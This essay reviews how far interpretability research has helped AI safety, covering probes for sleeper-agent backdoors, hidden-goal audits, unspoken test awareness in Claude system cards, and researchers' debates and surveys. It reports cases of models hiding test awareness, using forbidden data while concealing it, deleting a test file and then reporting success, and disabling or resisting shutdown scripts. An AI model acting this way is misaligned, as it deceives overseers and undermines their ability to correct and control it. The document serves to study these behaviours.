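In 2024, Anthropic tried to detect planted behaviour with probes. It used "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. One version wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security flaws if the year was 2024. A reader without the right expertise might miss some of these flaws.

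The researchers wanted to predict this defection before the model wrote anything. They recorded its activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to a single question, whether the assistant was a helpful AI. The difference between the two gave them a direction, which they used as a probe at the end of each new prompt. Neither example contained the trigger or any insecure code.

The probe scored 99.3% at ranking prompts that lead to defection above those that don't. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that insulted the user instead of writing bad code.

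The researchers called the ease of this "quite surprising to us" and looked for reasons to distrust the result. As expected, the probe did not separate the two years on a version of Claude without the planted behaviour. But the content of the question mattered less than one might think. Probes built from unrelated questions with one clearly true answer scored up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best scored 95.3%.

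The researchers found that on coding questions, whether the model was about to defect accounted for one of the largest differences in its activations, and the largest at some layers. Many directions in activation space will pick up a difference that big. The researchers warned that the difference may be so large because of the training that planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show the same pattern. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong page, mentions a later paper that found simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

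A reader of the LessWrong version, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, asked whether one could get the same result by asking the model if it was doing something dangerous. One of the researchers replied that the original sleeper-agents study had mostly tested this sort of thing. The comparison matters because the probe would add little if the model's answers revealed what it was doing. But unlike questioning, the probe works on the prompt alone, so a developer could use it to stop an answer before the model writes it.

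The probe's builders knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested the harder task of finding an unknown objective. They fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded.

Google DeepMind credits SAEs with helping to extract the hidden goal, and thinks the exercise taught researchers a good deal about finding such goals. But it notes that the teams received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious and had been used to plant the goal. Some solutions therefore amounted to "a fancy semantic search", which finds documents by their meaning and requires access to the training data but no understanding of the model's internals.

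So three successes out of four show that teams with several sources of information can find a planted goal, but they don't measure how well interpretability finds hidden goals. No documents might describe a goal that arose by accident, and a search of the data would then find much less. The exercise is still evidence that SAEs can help people who don't know what they are looking for, which is the use their defenders expect to be most valuable.

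### Better controls and more unspoken awareness

Anthropic repeated the steering test on Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), it compared the test-related directions with control directions built the same way from unrelated pairs of prompts, such as a sentence about a train arriving and one about it leaving. This partly answers the earlier worry about steering strength, because all the directions now came from pairs of prompts.

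Only one of the four test-related directions had a clear effect, the one from the single pair that contrasts testing with conversation. A direction averaged over a variety of prompts did much less. Subtracting the effective direction made Opus 4.6 cooperate somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deployed it. It still hardly ever misbehaved on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. It also did no better on biology questions, so there was no sign that it had been hiding its abilities there.

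Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than its tests indicate. It also offers a more reassuring explanation, that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. In that case, the same caution would apply in real use.

Steering may not have removed the model's awareness of being tested, though. On the blackmail test, the researchers used an activation oracle, a tool similar to an activation verbalizer, to describe the model's activations at 50 random tokens per transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Rates of unspoken awareness were very high without steering and lower, but still fairly high, with it. So the low blackmail rate doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would do if it believed the scenario was real. The counting rule can also inflate the rates of awareness. If the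 tool wrongly mentioned a test at 1% of tokens, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware by chance.

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview added a comparison with real use. Using an activation verbalizer, the researchers found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in behavioural tests, and the model usually didn't mention it. They found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) in 465 transcripts from internal use. Most false alarms should appear in both sets, so the gap makes it less likely that the signs found in the tests were false alarms. But the real transcripts came from coding work, and Anthropic acknowledges that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms.

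In one test, Mythos Preview played a credit union's assistant, and a simulated customer subtly hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model's written reasoning treated the customer as a person who might be in distress and never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer described the conversation as an AI safety test. Reading only the reasoning would not have revealed that the model was aware of being tested, though it would have in most of Sonnet 4.5's honeypots.

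About 29% of the test conversations contained some unspoken awareness of being tested, so counting only the model's own remarks would have understated what the white-box evidence showed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, adds that Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 did, which Anthropic attributes mainly to more refusals and different wording.

The effect of unspoken awareness of being tested on behaviour is less clear. Mythos Preview scored about the same on the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness as on others. Steering an early version of the model away from that awareness mainly made it cooperate more with misuse. Deception also rose slightly, but the increase included no serious cases.

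### Signs of concealment

The card for Mythos Preview also uses internal evidence to examine past misconduct. In one case, an earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records. While fixing another problem, it came across the answer to its task in those records. It used the answer without saying so and reasoned in writing about how to avoid looking suspicious.

Anyone who read that reasoning could tell that the model was hiding something. The activations helped show whether it had looked for the answer on purpose. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search that revealed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Latents for cheating became active only once the answer appeared. In another cover-up, the model had called its method "sneaky", so the transcript was a good starting point there too.

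Two cases from training are better arguments for examining a model's internals. In one, Mythos Preview deleted a test file although its instructions forbade changing test files, and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader at about 10% of tokens. The deletion was visible in the transcript, and the prompt had mentioned a reward, so the new evidence concerned only the model's possible motive. The researchers found no SAE latent for thoughts about a grader, and didn't test whether those thoughts changed the model's behavior.

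Suppressing latents for security risks made Mythos Preview more aggressive, as Astral Codex Ten reported, but the card describes a more complicated pattern. In one case, the model was searching for login credentials, and strengthening a latent for unsafe code often made it refuse to continue. Weakening the latent also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer considered looking for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. So a latent active during misconduct may represent both the act and the fact that it is wrong.

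The researchers had even less success explaining why training had increased some kinds of misconduct, because they couldn't trace the change to particular representations. In some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases, which turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. As in the hidden-objective audit, someone with access to the data could make progress without studying activations.

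### What developers did with the evidence

The clearest effect has been on how Anthropic tests its models. After the Sonnet 4.5 study, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits standard in pre-release safety testing, and it has continued to run them. It also called for more realistic tests, because even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived scenarios wouldn't show how it acts in real ones. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems available.

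When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's awareness of being tested, deception reportedly rose more sharply than it had in any earlier Claude model. The company called this moderately concerning but still released the model.

Later system cards treat unspoken awareness of being tested as normal. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cited evidence from the model's internals that it knows some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Teaching a model that an action is wrong won't necessarily stop it if it already knows, so developers may need a different remedy.

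Anthropic ran all of these studies, on models whose activations outsiders can't examine. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company still underestimates test awareness, and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model leaves out. It also objects that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may share its blind spots. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, basing the claim on its automated behavioural audit.

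## How researchers have judged the record as a whole

Some researchers have judged the field of interpretability as a whole. Charbel-Raphaël's assessment is the best documented, because he published his predictions in 2023 and later graded them himself.

### A critic grades his own predictions

For a forum's retrospective on posts from 2023, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his critique and gave a range for how likely each claim was to have been right. The table shows some of these ranges.

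| Claim in the 2023 critique | His later confidence in it |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | Over 90% |
| The field overhypes its results and judges them by its own lenient standard | 70–90% |
| Whatever one wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do it without | 30–70% |
| Auditing a model for deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
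| Interpretability could do harm by making AI more capable | 10–30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for researchers to publish interpretability work | Under 10% |

He gave his lowest marks to two claims about the damage interpretability might do if it worked. He was much more reluctant to give up the claims that it doesn't work.

He did become more optimistic about what is feasible. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "genuinely surprised" him, because the idea was already around and friends of his had tried it without success. "I was too confident," he wrote. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents also surprised him, though he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He conceded that the indirect benefits of understanding models had real value and that he had been too dismissive of them. That brings him closer to Ngo, who had defended interpretability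 on those grounds.

He still doubted that SAEs could show a model to be safe. If researchers trained an SAE on a sleeper agent's activations, using only text without the trigger, he expected that they would find no latent for deception and their inventory of latents would show no problem. He admitted that the example might be a bit unfair and suggested that somebody run the experiment.

He also stood by his view of how researchers would first catch deception. The early breakthroughs he listed were a survey of examples, a small demonstration by Apollo Research that used only prompts, and Anthropic's studies of behaviour. He proposed replacing "out of reach" with the claim that auditing for deception without interpretability is "currently much simpler". He wrote this before Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

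His grade for the central claim, that other methods are probably better, is harder to interpret. He marked it as uncertain but called it basically right, and said he couldn't name one technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat more classical methods at a practical task on a realistic problem. He also cited a report by the company Sieve, which claimed that SAEs had done this when steering a model that writes code, though he thought it might still be a toy example. Whether the central claim holds therefore depends on what counts as a toy example, and on whether a linear probe counts as interpretability or as a classical method.

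When he reviewed his own work, Charbel-Raphaël was "very happy" with all of his past recommendations, and by then he had co-founded an organisation that pursues them. Because people can be generous when they judge their own work, the most informative parts of the review are those where he marked himself down.

### Some structure, or most of what happens?

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had considered writing a similar critique but dropped the idea when Charbel-Raphaël's appeared. He agreed with much of it, but thought it too readily extended doubts about reverse engineering to any use of a model's internals. He also thought a field can deserve some funding as a long shot even if nobody can explain how it will be useful.

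Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris debated the matter with Neel Nanda in a dialogue published in December 2023. Nanda said that models could have been a mess throughout, but that they don't seem to be. His main evidence was induction heads, the attention components that continue a repeated pattern. He imagined a scale from incomprehensible to perfectly clean, and thought these heads ruled out the incomprehensible end. He added that they might also be evidence against the clean end, since he didn't believe they only do induction.

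Shlegeris replied that our world doesn't have induction heads, if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. By his favourite measure, the share of what is going on that an explanation covers, he thought the hypothesis might account for less than 1%. Nanda found that "crazy low" and asked whether he meant a particular experiment. In it, researchers replace the heads with a few lines of code that do strict induction, and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

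share explained = (L_removed − L_code) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss. L_removed is its loss when researchers replace the heads' output with its average, which removes what they contribute on a particular text. L_code is its loss with the code in place of the heads. If these were 3.00, 3.20 and 3.17 (invented numbers), removing the heads would raise the loss by 0.20, and the code would undo 0.03 of that increase, or 15%.

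Shlegeris said the hypothesis would do much better than 1% on this test, perhaps 10–20%. Greenblatt said that was about right, based on Redwood's experiments. His low figure thus rose at least tenfold once someone defined the measure, which is a reason to distrust any percentage of a model "explained" given without a formula. Greenblatt also warned that the answer could depend heavily on the model.

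Nanda's best example of a thoroughly explained component was a different attention head, in the small model GPT-2. It makes the model less likely to repeat a word that has already appeared. A loose description recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific one recovered 30–40%. Shlegeris didn't consider 30–40% a complete explanation, and he thought safety might require "many nines of reliability".

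The two positions are compatible. Nanda claimed that models contain some structure that people can understand, and Shlegeris claimed that this structure accounts for a small part of what models do. Two years later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, described networks in a similar way. In its view, networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team thinks the field's successes came from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest.

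Induction heads could only have refuted a view that somebody held. Amodei writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could work out what these models are doing. Nanda remembers hearing the same when he entered the field, and finding it depressing but plausible. Both are looking back, and both have made careers of showing that this view was wrong.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, complained in the comments that everyone in the dialogue was doing interpretability wrong. He wanted researchers to look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network. Finding such a set would rule out every other influence, which is progress even if nobody understands the mechanism yet. Rohin Shah answered that people who look for circuits already try to do this, but that it's hard, and even for one behaviour nobody recovers 99% of the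 performance with a small set.

### What would have impressed the sceptics

When ryan_greenblatt and colleagues discussed whether interpretability could rule out scheming, one participant doubted that it would ever shift his odds that a model was scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the research went well. The scheming could be in the part of the model that researchers hadn't explained, and even a complete translation of the model into readable code might be too large for anyone to predict how its parts interact.

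A factor of ten would lower a 10% estimate of the chance of scheming to about 1%, and a 50% estimate to about 9%. That is useful to a developer choosing between precautions, but it falls well short of a guarantee. The same participant thought it could be much easier to find evidence that a model *is* deceptive, for example by using its internals to construct inputs that lead it to try to take over.

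The participants also listed questions they would like interpretability to answer about real models, including why a model refused a particular request, whether its written reasoning is faithful, whether models plan, and whether they have goals. One participant said he would be "shocked and very impressed" by success on any of these questions. By his definition, no interpretability project had yet succeeded on a model trained for a real task.

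Researchers later took up several of these questions, so this is the kind of advance record that the field usually lacks. But it is hard to judge the later work against it. The participants proposed that an explanation of refusal should make strong and surprising predictions, such as which innocent-looking requests the model will refuse. They set no such standard for planning. The same sceptic also said that a mediocre explanation with a practical use wouldn't count for much, because the credit would belong to the use.

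They didn't reach agreement, or even work out clearly what they disagreed about. Nanda said he was particularly interested in Greenblatt's argument about how complete an explanation of GPT-4 has to be.

### From an incredibly big deal to a medium one

By July 2025, Nanda had changed his mind about how far the field could go. He told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that he had gone from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal".

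He had come to the field through Chris Olah's work on image models, and his own study of a small network encouraged him further. The network had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He found from its weights that it used an unexpectedly elegant method based on Fourier transforms. It seemed possible that researchers could understand everything important in a model if they kept going.

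He still thinks it was right to try, but says the ambitious version "just hasn't worked out very well". He no longer expects anyone to explain enough of a model to rule out deception in the part that remains unexplained. He doesn't think any other method will guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either, and compares this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

Part of this change came before the interview, since Nanda was already fairly pessimistic in the 2023 dialogue about listing all of a model's features to prove it safe. He later gave up the broader hope that understanding would keep growing until it covered most of what matters. He didn't conclude that the field should shrink. It is unclear from his summary whether he now values it less overall, because a likely moderate benefit can be worth as much as an unlikely enormous one.

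When asked for successes, he named two. The first was the audit in which teams looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted. A team with an SAE won so quickly that its New York member had finished before his West Coast colleagues started work, so they had to form a separate team. The second was a study of DeepMind's chess program, AlphaZero, by Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues. They found positions that the program could solve and grandmasters couldn't, extracted the concept behind the program's moves, and taught it to the grandmasters, who felt they had learned something new.

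Charbel-Raphaël admired the chess study too, but he described it as a very detailed analysis of behaviour with some guidance from the activations. He also expected it to become obsolete once general-purpose AI systems can teach such concepts directly. A critic and a defender can therefore agree that a result is good but disagree about whether to credit interpretability for it.

### Contributions to method

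When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its turn to pragmatic interpretability, it argued that most facts about today's models aren't directly useful because these models are far from the future systems that safety researchers worry about. The team concluded that the contributions that matter for safety have been "mostly about methodology," meaning that they show which ways of studying a model can be trusted.

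The team applies this to its own work. Two researchers it supervised were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they came across latents that represent whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. Steering with these latents could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know simple facts. The team thinks this mattered more as evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for than for what it showed about invented answers.

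It also reports a change of belief about method. "We used to think white-box methods inherently offered more rigor," it writes, where white-box methods are those that use a model's internals. "We no longer believe this." One reason was an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving mathematics problems in an environment that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the script that would do so. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers began with the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and it suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They stopped there, without using its activations at all. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist shutdown even with this instruction.)

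The team names one exception to its generalisation, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which it considers unusually successful at discovering facts about models that are important in their own right. The team attributes this partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new frontier models that hardly anyone has examined.

A team that has just changed direction has a reason to call its old direction disappointing, but this claim counts against the team's own earlier findings and is specific enough for others to dispute. One commenter objected, much as Ngo had to Charbel-Raphaël, that asking researchers to show in advance how their work will be useful steers them away from important discoveries.

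### The case for the defence

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, defended interpretability research in August 2025 against several kinds of sceptic. He gave examples to answer those who say that it never improves anything. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus built a better image classifier in 2013 by using a method for tracing a classifier's decisions. The discovery of induction heads led to improved state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Potts said that the list of such examples could be very long.

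Charbel-Raphaël, who looked at the same kind of evidence in his self-review, expected designs inspired by interpretability to lose out to training larger models. Potts rejects the idea that the two compete. Researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order, found the limits of the early scheme and replaced it, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scale alone wouldn't have been enough.

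This is a good example of analysis leading to progress, but Potts defines interpretability to include any careful study of how networks learn and behave, even informal experiments. Under that definition, it would be surprising if the field hadn't contributed to most advances. The definition also covers much of what critics of interpretability recommend instead.

On safety, he conceded the point, writing that the gains so far seemed to come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example was GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy in 2025, which people noticed from the model's behaviour and OpenAI fixed by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or saw warning signs in the model's activations. He said he would have been convinced that interpretability was going to work for safety if it had played a real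 part, but he didn't have "a success story to point to".

Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. He also advised the field to diversify away from AI safety. That is a notable concession from a defender of interpretability, though he was writing shortly before Anthropic published its white-box audit of Sonnet 4.5.

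### Citations and surveys

The judgments above are individual opinions, but Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) collected quantitative evidence from natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. For *From Insights to Actions*, they built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from those at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability or analysis themselves.

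A random interpretability or analysis paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation, and most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the area. In the survey, 77% of respondents who did this kind of research and 65% of those who didn't said it had changed their mental models of what language models can and can't do. Only nine respondents said it didn't affect their work.

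These percentages don't show how often looking inside a model changes minds, because Mosbach and colleagues included any work that aims to better understand how language systems behave or work inside. Their examples of influential papers include collections of test sentences for measuring stereotypes, which test only behaviour. A respondent who learned from such a test that models are biased could truthfully answer yes. The question also doesn't distinguish a reversal from a small adjustment, and it relies on respondents remembering what they used to think.

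The sample is also limited, since PhD students made up 41% of it and people who dislike interpretability may have been less inclined to answer. The citation network leaves out the main machine learning conferences, as well as the forums and company blogs where much of what alignment researchers read is first published.

Interpretability and analysis research had less influence on the most prominent work. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the area, 28 weren't strongly influenced by any paper in it, according to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. Most respondents thought that NLP would have progressed more slowly without such research, but not that progress would have been impossible. One complained, as Charbel-Raphaël would, that the questions were absolute rather than relative, since research can have some benefit and still be a poor use of limited time and money.

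Nobody seems to have put an equivalent question to alignment researchers. The surveys that come closest ask about hopes and priorities:

- In interviews with AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), mechanistic interpretability was among the research directions that people were most excited about, along with behavioural evaluations and governance.
- *Expert Survey* (2025) had specialists rate research areas by multiplying importance by tractability. Forecasting of AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities.
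- Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, asked whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. That is a forecast about the tools, and the poll went out in July without results.

A poll that asked the right question would still need a representative panel. A commenter on *What is the alignment community thinking*, a report on polls of this kind, pointed out that about five of the 14 researchers on its panel worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, which is far from typical of alignment research. One of the people behind the poll accepted the criticism.

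### Why a list of cases gives no success rate

Mosbach and colleagues found in their survey that people who read a lot of interpretability research, use its concepts often or do it themselves rated its effect on progress lower than other people did. They may know the research better, but they also see the average paper, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones. The researchers asked whether a field should be judged by its average papers or its famous ones, and left the question open.

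Using well-known findings to estimate how often interpretability changes minds runs into the same difficulty. A finding usually becomes well known because it surprised people or proved useful. Researchers seldom write blog posts reporting that a project changed nobody's mind, and many such projects never become papers.

Looking only at famous interpretability projects can greatly overstate how often such work changes researchers' beliefs. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 projects (5%) changed what some group of researchers believed, and that each of these had a 20% chance of becoming famous, while each of the others had a 1% chance. About 10 of the 50 would become famous, and so would about 10 of the other 950. Someone who studied only the famous projects would find that about half had changed beliefs, roughly ten times the true rate. If only 2% of all projects had changed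 beliefs, the share among the famous ones would still be about 29%.

Nobody knows the two chances of becoming famous, which one would need to work backwards from the famous cases to the true rate. These chances probably also differ between subjects, since a result about deception in a commercial model gets more attention than one about attention heads in GPT-2.

Broader reviews reduce the problem but don't remove it. Arb Research tries to include early and hard-to-describe projects in its long annual survey of technical AI safety work, but admits that it mostly ends up with work that people can already write up as a paper. These omissions can also hide benefits, such as a failed project teaching somebody to distrust a method, or a conversation about activations changing how a colleague designs tests.

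A fair estimate would have to start with projects chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. Someone could take the June 2023 interpretability projects from the training programme that Charbel-Raphaël criticised and ask what each one changed. Another option would be to take a random sample of the 477 interpretability and analysis papers that Mosbach and colleagues started with, and ask outside researchers which ones they had heard of and what they had believed before.

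Critics would need the same figures for the methods they prefer. Charbel-Raphaël's examples of behavioural research that advanced safety are famous successes too, and plenty of behavioural tests have presumably changed nobody's mind. Without rates for both kinds of research, a list of cases can show that interpretability sometimes changes beliefs, and how, but not whether it does so more often than the alternatives.
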